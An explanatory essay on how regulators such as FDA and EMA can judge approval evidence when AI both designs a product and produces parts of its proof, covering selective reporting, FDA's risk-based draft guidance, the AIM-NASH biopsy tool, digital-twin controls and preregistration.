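# Judging approval evidence when AI produced both the product and the proof

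## How approval evidence is made, and where AI now enters

Most countries forbid companies to sell a new medicine, run a nuclear reactor or carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until a public regulator has approved it. Industrial chemicals face a similar but usually lighter check. The regulator rarely runs the tests. The company seeking approval, called the applicant (in drug regulation, the sponsor), pays for the studies, chooses who carries them out, and submits the results with an argument that the product is safe enough and, for a medicine, that it works. The evidence file is everything the applicant submits.

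This arrangement is sensible because the applicant stands to profit, so it should bear the cost, and its staff know the product better than any official does. But the applicant also wants a particular answer, and much regulatory practice, from the random allocation of patients to the inspection of laboratories, exists to keep that wish from biasing the data. These safeguards were developed for people, who could run only so many studies and mostly did one part of the work each. AI systems now design some of the products and also do part of the measuring, simulating, analysing and writing for the approval file. It is not obvious that the safeguards still work when AI does both.

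### What goes into the file

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medicines in the United States. An applicant first tests a candidate drug in cells and animals, then files an investigational new drug application (IND) to begin trials in people. Phase 1 trials mostly test safety and dose in small groups. Phase 2 trials test for signs of benefit, and Phase 3 trials, with hundreds or thousands of patients, provide most of the proof. A pivotal trial is one that provides the main evidence that a drug works. In the usual design, a computer randomly assigns patients to the drug or a comparison such as a placebo, and neither patients nor doctors know who received which until the trial ends.

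The applicant then files for approval, with study reports, patient-level data and manufacturing records. FDA statisticians rerun the main analyses on the applicant's data and try variations, and inspectors visit some of the trial sites. The agency therefore has a fair chance of catching a mistake in the data it receives, but a much poorer chance of noticing an analysis that the applicant ran and left out of the filing.

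Under the European Union's REACH regulation, a company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a chemical substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency. The evidence file, or dossier, covers the substance's identity, uses and hazards, such as whether it irritates skin, damages genes or poisons fish. Larger tonnages require more data. The company pays laboratories to run the tests to standard protocols. It may sometimes replace a test with an inference, either by read-across, which infers the hazard from data on similar chemicals, or from a QSAR (quantitative structure-activity relationship) model, which predicts a chemical's properties from its molecular structure. The agency checks every dossier for completeness but examines only a share of them in depth, often after the substance is on the market. A registration therefore gives less assurance than a drug approval,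 and an error in a dossier can remain uncorrected for years.

Nobody can test a finished reactor to destruction, so the applicant writes a safety analysis report arguing that the design meets its safety requirements. The report lists accidents that the plant must withstand, such as a broken coolant pipe. For these accidents, the applicant uses computer codes to calculate whether the fuel stays cool enough and the radiation stays inside. Experiments on smaller rigs show how far to trust the codes. In the United States, staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission read the report, send written questions and run some calculations of their own. Aircraft approval relies on tests of the aircraft itself as well as calculations. The manufacturer and the aviation authority agree on whether to show compliance with each requirement by ground test, flight test or calculation. The US Federal Aviation Administration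 delegates many of the compliance findings to engineers employed by the manufacturer.

Approval files therefore differ widely in how much they rely on observation. A drug file relies on what happened to patients, a reactor file relies largely on calculation, and a chemical dossier can rely mainly on either.

### False positives and selective reporting

Patients who take a drug that does nothing may still, by luck, do better than patients who don't take it. The usual statistical test limits how often such luck is mistaken for an effect. At the 5% level, a trial of a useless drug will give a "significant" result 5% of the time. That result is a false positive, which means it shows an effect, or safety, where there is none.

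The 5% holds for one test. Say an applicant runs k independent tests of effects that do not exist. Each test correctly comes out negative with probability 0.95, and all of them do with probability 0.95^k, so the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95^k.

The chance of at least one fluke is 23% for five tests, 40% for ten, 64% for twenty, and more than 99% for a hundred. Half of these flukes will make the drug look harmful, and no applicant would build a case on those. But the chance that twenty tests produce at least one favourable fluke to show the regulator is still 40% (1 − 0.975^20).

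Twenty analyses of one dataset use the same patients and share the same chance variation, so the false positive rate rises less than it would if the analyses were independent. If the test statistics follow a normal distribution and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the chance of at least one false positive among the twenty is about 42%. With a correlation of 0.9, it falls to about 16%. It returns to 5% only when the analyses are perfectly correlated.

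Running many tests does no harm if the regulator knows about all of them. The simplest correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, so each of twenty tests must meet a threshold of 0.25%. But selective reporting, which means choosing which studies, analyses or model runs to report based on their results, hides the number of tests. A regulator who sees one significant result can't tell from that result alone whether it came from one test or twenty.

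The same problem arises in reverse with safety, where repeating a study can hide a real hazard. A study with an 80% chance of detecting a hazard misses it one time in five. An applicant who runs five such studies independently on a dangerous product has a 67% chance of getting at least one clean result (1 − 0.8^5), and if it submits only that one, the file shows no sign of the hazard. The cost of animal studies limits this kind of repetition, but simulations have no such limit. An AI system that writes and runs its own code can try hundreds of variants of an analysis in an afternoon, and the applicant's staff may not know how many it tried.

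### Five jobs for AI

"AI in the evidence" can mean quite different things, and it helps to separate them by the job the system does.

| Job | Medicine | Chemical | Reactor or aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design the product | Propose a molecule | Propose a substance with a wanted property | Propose a core layout or a wing shape |
| Predict or simulate its effects | Estimate drug levels in the body | Predict toxicity from structure | Simulate an accident or a flight load |
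| Measure outcomes | Grade a scan | Score tissue slides from an animal study | Find cracks in inspection images |
| Analyse data | Adjust for differences between patient groups | Fit a dose-response curve | Estimate a failure rate from test results |
| Write the file | Draft study reports | Draft hazard summaries | Draft chapters of the safety analysis report |

FDA officials have described several of these uses in real submissions. In *FDA officials*, Eglovitch (2025) reported from an agency workshop that applicants use AI to select patients, predict outcomes, model how a drug behaves in the body, and watch for harms after a drug goes on sale. RAPS, the regulatory professionals' society, adds two uses that directly affect a study's result: adjusting for confounding (differences between groups that could be mistaken for an effect of the drug) and building "digital twins", which are simulated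 versions of patients. Selecting patients does not fit neatly into the table because it is a kind of prediction that also changes who is in the trial, and so which patients the result applies to.

Hussein Ezzeldin, an FDA official, told a meeting that AI models are good at finding patterns but poor at finding rare events (Eglovitch, 2026, in *DIA*). This weakness matters for safety because serious side effects are often rare.

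Any one of these uses can be sound on its own, but the risk grows when one system does several of the jobs. Suppose a toxic molecule gets past the designing model's safety filter one time in ten, and past a second prediction model one time in ten. If the two models err independently, one toxic molecule in a hundred gets past both. If they are the same model, the second check catches nothing new, and one in ten still gets through. Two models from different vendors can come close to that rate if both learned from the same public database, with the same gaps and wrong entries. Whether or not the models err independently, the evidence file contains two analyses that agree.

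Design makes this worse, because searching millions of candidates for a high score tends to turn up those that the scoring overrates. Later in the process, if the model that predicted which patients would improve also grades their scans, its grading errors may favour its own prediction. A system that drafts the report from its own analysis has no separate source to check for errors against.

Drug companies have always done all five jobs under one roof, with the same commercial interest in each. The arrangement has coped with interested parties for a long time, mainly because somewhere in the chain there was a physical measurement that the applicant could not argue away. A chemist, a pathologist and a statistician also tend to make different mistakes, so one of them may spot what another missed, whereas two models that look just as separate on an organisation chart can still share their errors.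 If a physical measurement remains, and people or instruments take it without help from the model under test, a shared error made earlier in the chain has a good chance of being found.

### How far this had gone by late 2026

The clearest numbers come from FDA, though they are rough. *FDA sees rapid uptick in drug and biologic submissions with AI/ML components* (Eglovitch, 2023) reports an official's count of three submissions with AI or machine-learning elements in 2018 and 170 in 2022. FDA's page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* gives a total of more than 500 from 2016 to 2023, covering laboratory work, clinical trials, manufacturing and monitoring after approval. Eglovitch later reported that the agency's main drug centre had received more than 1,000 between 2016 and October 2025, and that investigational new drug applications (INDs) alone accounted for 248 in 2024.

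In June 2026 an official again said "over 1,000", this time for the drug centre and the biologics centre together, as Eglovitch noted. This is hardly a new count, so it cannot show whether growth continued. The totals also don't show how much the submissions depended on AI. An IND is a request to start testing a drug, not a claim that it works, and a model that helped with recruitment counts the same as one that produced a main result. Asked whether the agency would publish more about the 1,000 submissions, the official said that some of the information is confidential and that FDA is still working out how to share the rest.

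US federal agencies have called AI "Super Intelligence" since an executive order of 29 September 2026. The legal definition has not changed, and FDA (2026) states that the order creates no new requirement for applicants. On its web hub, FDA (2026) says AI is spreading across nearly all the product areas the agency regulates.

AI-designed medicines are at an earlier stage than the submission counts might suggest. No drug widely accepted as AI-discovered had won FDA approval by mid-October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026), a vendor's review of the field. Neither of the two most often mentioned candidates appears in FDA's *Novel Drug Approvals for 2026* (2026), which lists 46 new drugs up to 9 October.

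Rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (a progressive scarring of the lungs), fits the label better. Its developer, Insilico Medicine (2026), used one AI tool to pick the protein that the drug blocks and another to generate the molecule, and has a third that predicts clinical trial outcomes. All three belong to the company's platform, so a single platform already does at least two of the five jobs. In a Phase 2a trial of 71 patients, those on 60 mg once a day gained an average of 98.4 mL in forced vital capacity (the air a person can force out after a full breath) over 12 weeks, while the placebo group lost an average of 20.3 mL. This evidence is promising but weak, because false positives are common when groups are small and the result isn't the trial's primary outcome. The patients were split among three dosing schedules and a placebo, about eighteen per group, and the primary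 objective was safety, with lung function among the secondary and exploratory analyses.

The Phase 3 trial is a much harder test. It lasts 52 weeks and randomly assigns 320 patients to the drug or a placebo, and neither the patients nor their doctors know who gets which. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first dose in September.

Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda, is closer to a decision. The FDA is giving it priority review and should decide in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). Takeda's Phase 3 results cover nearly 3,000 patients. In a head-to-head trial, 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin at week 16, compared with 14% on the rival drug Sotyktu.

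It is debatable whether AI discovered zasocitinib. A Takeda executive quoted in Dermatology Times credits AI with greatly increasing the number of compounds researchers could design and screen. Extrapolations describes the method as physics-based modelling, which calculates how tightly a molecule binds to its target, and IntuitionLabs points out that another company had already shown the target to be a good one. The sceptics have the stronger case if "discovered" means finding a new way to treat the disease. The answer makes little difference to FDA reviewers, who can judge the drug on what happened to the patients.

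In medicine, it is reassuring that both drugs go through ordinary human trials, and there is some evidence that trials catch what the design tools miss. A 2024 analysis in *Drug Discovery Today*, summarised by IntuitionLabs, found that 80 to 90% of AI-discovered molecules succeeded in Phase 1, compared with 40 to 65% historically. In Phase 2, which begins to test whether a drug works, the rate was about 40%, similar to that of other drugs. These results cover few drugs, but they suggest that AI has become better at designing molecules people can tolerate than at identifying which ones will help them. A fully closed loop, in which AI designs a drug and also supplies the evidence for approving it without any independent measurement, is still only a possibility.

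AI is closer to producing both the product and the proof where approval applications already rely on prediction. In medicine, that is mostly the work before human trials. Insilico and its collaborators, for instance, have used an AI-driven automated laboratory to test how blocking rentosertib's target affects ageing cells. AI is closer still in chemicals, where a company could design a substance with one model and complete parts of the dossier with predictions from another model trained on the same published toxicity data, provided the agency accepts them. For the most serious questions, such as harm to fertility, European regulators still generally want animal data. In the United States, a company need not test a new chemical before notifying the Environmental Protection Agency, and the agency's staff often predict its hazards from its structure.

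For decades, reactor developers have used calculations to predict how accidents would unfold, and some now also use AI to draft licensing documents. If a developer used a fast AI substitute for an accident simulation code both to guide the design and to analyze its safety, the same error could affect both the reactor and the case for its safety. No animal or patient trials would catch that error before approval, so experiments on test rigs or the regulator's own calculations would have to.

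## Deciding how much proof an AI result in a drug application needs

FDA reviewers can't examine every AI result in a drug application with equal care, and most results don't need it. An error in a model that helps a company find trial sites may do patients little harm, but an error in a model that supplies the control group for a pivotal trial can get a useless drug approved. In January 2025, the agency issued a draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, that proposes a way to distinguish such cases. It takes applicants through seven steps, from stating the question the model helps answer to deciding whether the model is good enough to answer it.

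### The seven steps

The applicant begins by stating the question. In FDA's example, an imaginary Drug A sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours of observation after a dose. The company now wants to use a model to identify low-risk participants, so the question is which participants don't need to stay.

Step two defines the context of use, the specific role the model's output plays in answering the question. The applicant must also state whether other evidence will help answer it. For Drug A, the model uses laboratory values and other facts recorded before dosing to classify participants as low or high risk, and no other evidence is used in the decision.

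In step three the applicant rates the model risk, which combines model influence and decision consequence. Model influence is how much the model's output counts relative to the other evidence on the question. Decision consequence is how much harm a wrong answer could do, considering both severity and likelihood. The applicant rates the two separately, so a small role for the model doesn't lower the rating for decision consequence. Drug A's model rates high on both, which makes it high risk.

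FDA's other example is Drug B, an injectable medicine in multidose vials. An AI camera system checks the fill level of every vial. The consequence is high because a badly filled vial could lead to a medication error. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample of vials from each batch, so FDA rates the model's influence as low and its overall risk as medium.

That rating looks too low. Sampling will catch a fault that affects a whole batch but will usually miss a scattered one. If 1% of the vials are underfilled and the manufacturer measures 20, the chance that the sample includes an underfilled one is 18% (1 − 0.99^20). The camera is therefore almost the only check for scattered faults. A second source of evidence reduces a model's influence only over the errors that source can detect, so a reviewer should ask which errors those are before accepting a low rating.

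Step four is a plan for showing that the model can be trusted in its context of use, in more or less detail according to the risk. For a high-risk model FDA may ask for all of the following and more:

- the model's inputs, outputs and structure, and the reasons for choosing it
- the data used to develop it, who labelled them and how, and the origin of any ready-made model it builds on
- its performance on test data that played no part in development, such as data from a different trial or hospital system, with confidence intervals
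- how the "correct" answers in the test data were obtained, and how reliable that method is
- where a person reviews the output, the performance of the person and the model together

In steps five and six, the applicant carries out the plan and writes a report that includes any departures from it. The applicant discusses with FDA whether to submit the report or keep it available on request, for instance during an inspection. In step seven, the applicant or FDA decides whether the model is adequate. If it isn't, the applicant can add other evidence to rely less on the model, gather more data or test the model more rigorously, add safeguards, change the modelling approach, or narrow or abandon the use.

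FDA adapted the ideas in the first three steps from an engineering standard for physics-based simulations of medical devices. Neither of the draft's two examples goes beyond step three, and the draft sets no pass marks. An applicant can learn from it that the Drug A model needs stronger evidence than the Drug B camera, but not how many reactions the model may miss. Applicants and reviewers have to settle that limit case by case.

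### Still a draft

FDA had not finalised the guidance by the middle of 2026. Eglovitch reported that an official said in June that the agency was working through more than 1,400 comments, and FDA still calls the document a draft on its page about AI in drug development. Staff changes may delay the final version. Bilodeau (2026, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*) reported in July that the commissioner, the chief AI officer and the acting chief information officer had all left, although the acting commissioner called AI a top priority. The agency's drug centre also plans further guidance on checking AI-based software in manufacturing and clinical investigations, according to Eglovitch (2026, *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*).

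Even if finalised, the draft would be only a recommendation, as all FDA guidance is, and applicants could still use another approach that satisfies the law. Its practical value is that companies can use it to see what reviewers are likely to ask.

In January 2026, FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the European Union, jointly released ten principles for using AI to generate evidence about drugs. EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026) covers the same topics more briefly. Developers should define a clear context of use, validate the model in proportion to its risk, and document where data came from and how they processed them. They should test the whole system, including the people who use it, re-evaluate it periodically, and explain its limits in plain language. The remaining principles concern ethics, compliance with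 standards, expertise from several fields, and sound model design. JD Supra's *FDA and EMA Provide Guiding Principles for AI in Drug Development* objects that the principles give companies no concrete instructions for showing they have followed them. The objection is fair, and a reviewer assessing a particular application will get more from the draft. But the two agencies now use the same terms, which should make it easier for a company to prepare one body of evidence for both.

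### Scoring liver biopsies with AIM-NASH

A tool that both agencies have accepted is the best precedent for how much proof is enough. MASH (formerly NASH) is a disease in which fat builds up in the liver and causes inflammation and scarring. Trials of MASH drugs often rely on biopsies, which pathologists score for fat, inflammation, ballooning (swollen, damaged liver cells) and fibrosis (scarring). The scores can determine both who may join a trial and whether the drug is judged to have worked.

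Pathologists disagree a good deal about these scores. PathAI's tool, AIM-NASH, scores a digital image of the biopsy and highlights the areas each score is based on. Reuters' *EU health regulator clears use of AI tool in fatty liver disease* (2025) reports that PathAI trained it on more than 100,000 annotations by 59 pathologists, who assessed over 5,000 biopsies from nine large trials.

EMA accepted the tool in early 2025 through a procedure called qualification. The agency accepts a method for a stated use in any company's trials, so later applicants need not prove it again from the beginning. EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) describes the validation. PathAI tested the models on an internal test set and then on a held-out one, using acceptance criteria it had set in advance for each, and then locked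 the software. In the main studies, two expert readers scored each biopsy, and a third settled disagreements. PathAI treated the resulting score as the correct answer and compared how closely individual pathologists and AIM-NASH each matched it.

The measure of agreement was a weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the final study, which tested the tool in its intended conditions, the tool was superior to individual pathologists on inflammation and ballooning. On fat and fibrosis it was non-inferior, meaning worse by no more than a margin set in advance. *Artificial Intelligence-Powered Quality Assurance*, a review, reports that this study included over 1,400 biopsies and 13,000 independent reads from four trials.

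PathAI also tested whether the tool gives the same score twice. It produced identical scores when run five times on the same images. When laboratory staff scanned the slides again, the scores agreed less well, as the figures from EMA show:

| Feature | AIM-NASH, rescanned at the same site | AIM-NASH, scanned at different sites | Two pathologists, same biopsy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | 93% | 86% | 70% |
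| Inflammation | 96% | 85% | 45% |
| Ballooning | 96% | 91% | 56% |
| Fibrosis | 93% | 87% | 62% |

The target was 85% agreement. Across sites, only agreement on ballooning exceeded it by more than chance could explain. EMA accepted PathAI's argument that the results were still much better than pathologists achieve. Agreement was lower for the mildest fibrosis, at around 70%, but the study had only 21 such samples.

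Consistency is a lower standard than accuracy, because a tool can consistently make the same mistake. The "correct" answers here are also only expert consensus. However, there is some evidence that the scores relate to patients' health. *AI-based automation of enrollment criteria and endpoint assessment in clinical trials* describes the development of the tool, now called AIM-MASH, and reports that its finer-grained scores predicted how long patients with advanced fibrosis went without their disease progressing.

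The agreed context of use is narrow. One central pathologist must check that the biopsy is usable, look at the tool's output, and accept or reject each score. The slides must come from one scanner model, and the opinion covers only the locked version of the tool. A major change, such as a substantial amount of new training data, may require a new qualification. PathAI received EMA's advice on the plan in 2021 and applied in June 2023. Its *Follow-up Qualification List of Issues Response* shows that EMA sent at least two rounds of questions. FDA (2025) qualified the tool that December, the first AI tool for drug development it had qualified. It described the evidence more modestly, saying that pathologists using AIM-NASH matched the expert consensus about as well as individual pathologists did.

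AIM-NASH is probably medium risk by the logic of FDA's vial example, because the consequence of a wrong decision is high but the pathologist limits the tool's influence. However, the pathologist is a weaker check than vial sampling, which provides a separate measurement, because the pathologist sees the tool's score before deciding and may be inclined to agree with it. PathAI partly addressed this concern by testing both the tool alone and pathologists using it.

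In a randomised trial, the same tool scores the biopsies from both groups, so its random errors tend to blur a real difference between the groups and don't systematically favour the drug. An error caused by the treatment would be more dangerous. If a drug changed how liver tissue takes up the stain, and the tool scored the change as less scarring, treated patients would appear to improve when they had not. The validation slides came from trials of three drugs, which gives some protection, but a drug that works differently could still expose such an error. A reviewer could reasonably ask for a blinded manual reading of a sample of biopsies from any new class of drug.

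The tool also lets a company choose between AI and manual readings of the same trial. *Artificial Intelligence-Powered Quality Assurance* notes that AI scoring of finished trials found significant effects that manual reading had missed, as a more precise instrument sometimes should. But reporting whichever reading looks better would be selective reporting, so the protocol has to name the reading that counts before anyone sees the results. A re-analysis of the past ATLAS trial by PathAI's researchers needs particular caution. It found that "responders" on treatment had a greater change in fibrosis than patients on placebo (P = 0.02). Patients become responders after randomisation, so selecting them breaks up the groups that randomisation made comparable.

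### Digital twins as a covariate

A digital twin in a drug trial is often just a model's prediction of how a patient would do on placebo, based on what is known about the patient at enrolment. The trial still randomises patients to the drug or placebo. The statistician then uses the prediction as a covariate, meaning a baseline characteristic that the analysis adjusts for, as trials have long done with age or disease severity.

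Call a patient's actual outcome Y and the predicted outcome M. The adjusted estimate of the drug's effect is

(mean Y on drug − mean Y on placebo) − b × (mean M on drug − mean M on placebo),

where b is the slope of the line relating outcomes to predictions. If the drug group happens to contain more patients who were going to do well anyway, the second term removes that head start.

The adjustment also reduces the noise. If outcomes have variance σ², the part left after subtracting b × M has variance

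σ² − 2b × Cov(Y, M) + b² × Var(M).

This variance is smallest when b = Cov(Y, M)/Var(M), where it equals σ²(1 − R²) and R is the correlation between predicted and actual outcomes. The number of patients a trial needs is proportional to this variance, so it is also multiplied by 1 − R².

Suppose a symptom score has a standard deviation of 10 points and the company wants a 90% chance of detecting a true benefit of 3 points at the 5% level. Each group needs 2 × (1.96 + 1.282)² × 10² / 3² patients, which is 234, or 468 in total. If the twin's predictions have a correlation of 0.5 with outcomes, R² is 0.25 and the trial needs 352 patients in total. If R² is 0.5, the total is 234.

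Those savings are relative to a trial that adjusts for nothing, but most trials can already adjust for severity at enrolment. The useful figure is the improvement over that ordinary adjustment. If severity alone explains 40% of the variance and the twin raises that to 50%, the trial shrinks from 282 patients to 234. This is a saving of 17%, though a sales presentation might show the 50% saving over no adjustment.

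The estimate stays valid even if the model is poor, because the model makes its predictions from information recorded before randomisation, and chance alone decides who gets the drug. The predictions are therefore the same in both groups on average, whether they are accurate, biased or random. If the model predicts a result 5 points too high for every patient, it adds 5 to both means and the error cancels. If its predictions are useless, b will be close to zero and the analysis will be nearly the same as one without the twin. Estimating b adds a little error in a small trial, but this hardly matters in a trial of this size.

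A model that performs worse than expected reduces the trial's statistical power, its chance of detecting a real effect. If the company enrols 234 patients because it expects an R² of 0.5, but the R² turns out to be 0.1, the chance of detecting the 3-point benefit falls from 90% to about 68%. The chance of a false positive remains 5%.

This protection fails if the model uses anything recorded after randomisation, because the treatment may have affected it. It also fails if the company tries several twins and keeps the one that gives the best result, so the company must fix both the model and the analysis before it sees the outcomes. The simple arithmetic applies to differences in averages. Adjusting an odds ratio or a hazard ratio can change the quantity that the trial estimates, so the company should state that quantity in advance.

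A twin carries less risk of a false positive than a tool that reads biopsies, though it can sound more worrying. Unlike a faulty scoring tool, a faulty twin used in this way can't favour the drug in a randomised trial. A reviewer therefore needs firm proof of when the company locked the twin's model and what went into it, but can accept weaker proof of how well it predicts.

A smaller trial provides less evidence about safety. Halving the trial from 468 patients to 234 also halves the number who take the drug, from 234 to 117. For a side effect that affects one patient in a hundred, the chance of seeing at least one case falls from 90% to 69%. The twin can't make up for that, because it predicts what would have happened without the drug.

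### Simulated and external control groups

Some companies would like to go further and give the drug to every participant. They would then compare the results with an external control group, such as patients in hospital records or the placebo groups of older trials, or with a simulated one, in which a model predicts how the participants would have done without the drug. This can be reasonable because patients with a rare disease may be too few to split into two groups, and people with a fatal one may refuse to risk a placebo. Eglovitch reports that FDA officials have seen a growing number of submissions that combine AI with "real-world evidence", meaning evidence collected outside trials.

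The digital twin that was harmless as a covariate is now the whole control group. The estimated effect is the participants' average outcome minus their average predicted outcome, and this equals

true effect + (average outcome without the drug − average predicted outcome).

The bracketed term is the model's average error for these patients. In a randomised trial, this error would appear on both sides of the comparison and cancel, but here it remains in the result.

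Suppose 234 patients take a drug that does nothing, in a trial that uses the same symptom score as before. The model predicts an average result without treatment that is slightly too poor, by 1.5 points. If the analysis treats that prediction as exact, the useless drug has a 63% chance of showing a statistically significant benefit. Enrolling four times as many patients raises the chance to more than 99%. The larger trial doesn't provide the usual extra reassurance because it only measures the model's error more precisely.

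A high R² doesn't help either, because correlation is unaffected by a constant error. A model can rank patients almost perfectly and still predict every score 1.5 points too low. That error is irrelevant when the predictions are used as a covariate, but it is the main thing to check when they serve as a control group. Evidence that supports one use of a model may therefore be nearly useless for the other, which is the best argument for FDA's insistence on a context of use.

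Such errors are easy to make. Volunteers for trials are often fitter than patients in hospital records. Standard treatment may have improved since the model's data were collected. Clinics may measure the outcome less carefully than trial staff, or at different times. The start of follow-up also matters in survival data, because trial participants must have lived long enough to enrol, while an external group followed from diagnosis includes people who died before they could have enrolled.

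An applicant can test for this by running the locked model on the placebo groups of past randomised trials that it didn't learn from. The report should give the average error in each trial as well as the correlation. If the errors range from −2 to +2 points, a claimed benefit of 3 points is weak evidence, while a benefit of 15 points would be hard to attribute to model error. The reviewer can also calculate how large an error would erase the claimed benefit and judge whether an error of that size is plausible.

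These checks need individual patient records, which can be difficult to obtain and submit. In November 2026, FDA asked for ideas on how applicants could submit these records more effectively (RAPS, *FDA seeks input on addressing patient-level data challenges for RWD/RWE*).

Under FDA's method, a model that replaces the control group of a pivotal trial belongs with Drug A, because its influence and the consequence of an error are both high. A suitable remedy from step seven is to reduce the model's influence by randomising some patients to a control group, even a small one. If two patients receive the drug for each one on placebo, most participants still get it, and the twin can go back to being a covariate. External controls are easiest to defend when randomisation is impractical, untreated patients follow a predictable course, and the drug's effect is far larger than any likely error in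 the model.

### Does rating by risk work?

The case for FDA's approach is that no single standard would suit all these uses. Henderson argues in *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development* that the same algorithm might need only light checks when it flags manufacturing anomalies for a person to review, but a full assessment when it supports a claim about safety or efficacy. Suppose Drug A's model misses one in ten of the participants who will have the reaction. If 50 people in a trial of 1,000 are going to have it, the model would miss five, who would then be sent home. The same miss rate would be acceptable in a tool that suggests which documents to proofread first. A fixed threshold strict enough for Drug A would require a lot of unnecessary work on the proofreading tool, and reviewers who already face hundreds of AI submissions a year have little time for it.

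The approach also gives companies a reason to keep independent evidence, because an applicant who adds a physical measurement or a randomised control group lowers the model's influence and has to prove less about the model. It can be used even when nobody understands how a neural network works inside, which is often the case.

The draft's weaknesses matter more when AI is involved throughout a drug's development. FDA leaves drug discovery out of the draft, which is reasonable for a molecule that will go through ordinary trials, but less so when a prediction replaces an experiment. A reviewer assessing a toxicity model needs to know whether the company also used that model, or a closely related one, to choose the molecule, but FDA doesn't ask for this information in the draft. Henderson notes that EMA's framework covers discovery.

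FDA also excludes operational uses, such as drafting a submission, provided they don't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. This condition is sensible, but the applicant decides whether a use meets it. An AI system that corrects the grammar of a study report clearly qualifies, but if the same system chooses which analyses go in the summary and which go in an appendix, it can change what a busy reviewer believes the study found.

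The applicant also makes the first rating of model risk, and a lower rating means less work. FDA encourages companies to discuss the rating early and expects to comment on it, but a company can skip that discussion, and some reports may stay in its own files until an inspector asks for them. Of the two ratings, influence is easier to understate because the applicant describes what other evidence there is. A company might call a simulated control group "supportive" when the only other evidence is a trial without a control group. A reviewer can check that label by setting aside the model's output and asking whether the conclusion still holds. If it doesn't, the model's influence is high. This check is especially important when approval depends on one pivotal trial, now FDA's default, because there is no second trial that could reveal an error.

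The hardest problem is that the applicant assesses each model separately, while errors can arise from how the models combine. For example, EMA accepted AIM-NASH both for enrolling patients and for measuring their outcomes. Suppose a trial admits only patients above a certain fibrosis score, and 10% of those admitted got in because the tool scored their first biopsy too high. If half of them receive a correct score at the end, 5% of all participants will seem to have improved although their livers haven't changed. Manual scoring has the same flaw. In a randomised trial, the false improvement appears equally in both groups, so it doesn't bias the comparison. But if a model trained on ordinary hospital patients supplies the control group, only the treated patients show the false improvement, and the drug appears to help an extra 5% of patients. The comparison would be wrong even if the biopsy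 tool passed its own assessment and the control model predicted ordinary patients' outcomes correctly.

In its draft, FDA asks for some of the information needed to catch this, such as the data behind each model and the origin of any ready-made model it uses, but doesn't ask anyone to put the answers side by side. A reviewer could request a single list of every model that contributed to the evidence, including those used in discovery, with the data each was trained on and the later steps that used its output. The list would also show which measurements didn't depend on any of the models.

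## Fixing the analysis before the results exist

Even with a complete list of the models behind an application, a reviewer can't know how many analyses the applicant tried with them. The usual remedy for selective reporting is preregistration. The applicant commits to a study's question, data and analysis in a dated document, and publishes it or files it with the regulator before anyone can know the results. If the study report later differs from that document, a reviewer can see the change and ask why.

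### What the plan has to lock

Each choice that the plan leaves open gives the applicant another chance of a lucky result.

| The plan fixes | If it didn't, an applicant could |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Notice a benefit in women under 50 and present the trial as a study of women under 50 |
| Data | Add a hospital, or drop a year of records, because the result improves |
| Exclusions | Remove patients who did badly on the drug for "not following the protocol" |
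| Outcome | Measure ten symptoms and name the one that improved as the main one |
| Statistical test | Try several ways of handling patients who dropped out and keep the best |
| Stopping rule | Watch the results come in and stop the study on a good day |

The stopping rule is easy to overlook because each look at the data seems harmless. If an applicant tests a useless drug at the 5% level after each 20% of the patients, and stops as soon as the result is significant, the chance of a false positive is 14%. With ten looks, it is 19%. Trials that need early looks, for instance to protect patients from a harmful drug, use a stricter threshold at each look to keep the overall chance of a false positive at 5%.

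A plan also has to be specific enough to commit the analysis to one outcome. Dozens of outcomes could count as "improvement in depression", so a plan needs wording such as "change in a named symptom score from enrolment to week 8, in every randomised patient, with missing scores handled by a stated method".

Using AI adds more choices to an analysis. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, may change its answers when someone rewords the question, so an applicant can keep rewording it until the model gives the answers they want. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) provides a template for a plan that fixes these choices in advance. "P-hacking" means trying analyses until one is statistically significant. The plan gives the full prompt, the settings (such as the temperature, which controls how random the answers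 are), and whether the model sees one item at a time or several.

The rules for output parsing, which turns the model's text into data, need the same care. The plan should say which answers count as valid, how to handle answers that fit no category, and how many unusable answers would disqualify the model. For an ordinary study with an existing model, it should name the exact version, because a vendor may update a model without changing its name. It should also fix the number of runs and how to combine their results. Otherwise, an applicant whose model gives varying answers could run it ten times and report only the best result.

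### What registration did for drug trials

Drug regulation shows clearly what happens without a binding record. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner and colleagues, 2008) compared FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with what medical journals had published. FDA judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the 36 that FDA judged negative or questionable, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a way that suggested the drug worked, and only three were published with results that matched FDA's judgment. A doctor who relied on the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, but FDA's figure was 51%. The drugs also looked 32% more effective in the published trials than in the full set.

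Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) explain in a follow-up with the same title that FDA knew about the missing trials because it receives the protocols before the studies begin. In 30 trials of four newer antidepressants, they found that journals had reported 47% of the negative ones accurately, up from 11%. Two of the trials that journals still misreported tested desvenlafaxine. Both had failed, but journals published them only as a single pooled analysis, which handled dropouts by a method other than the main one planned and reached significance. When Turner and colleagues pooled the original main results, the effect was not significant (P = 0.27). Readers of the journal article had little reason to suspect the switch, which anyone with the protocol could find.

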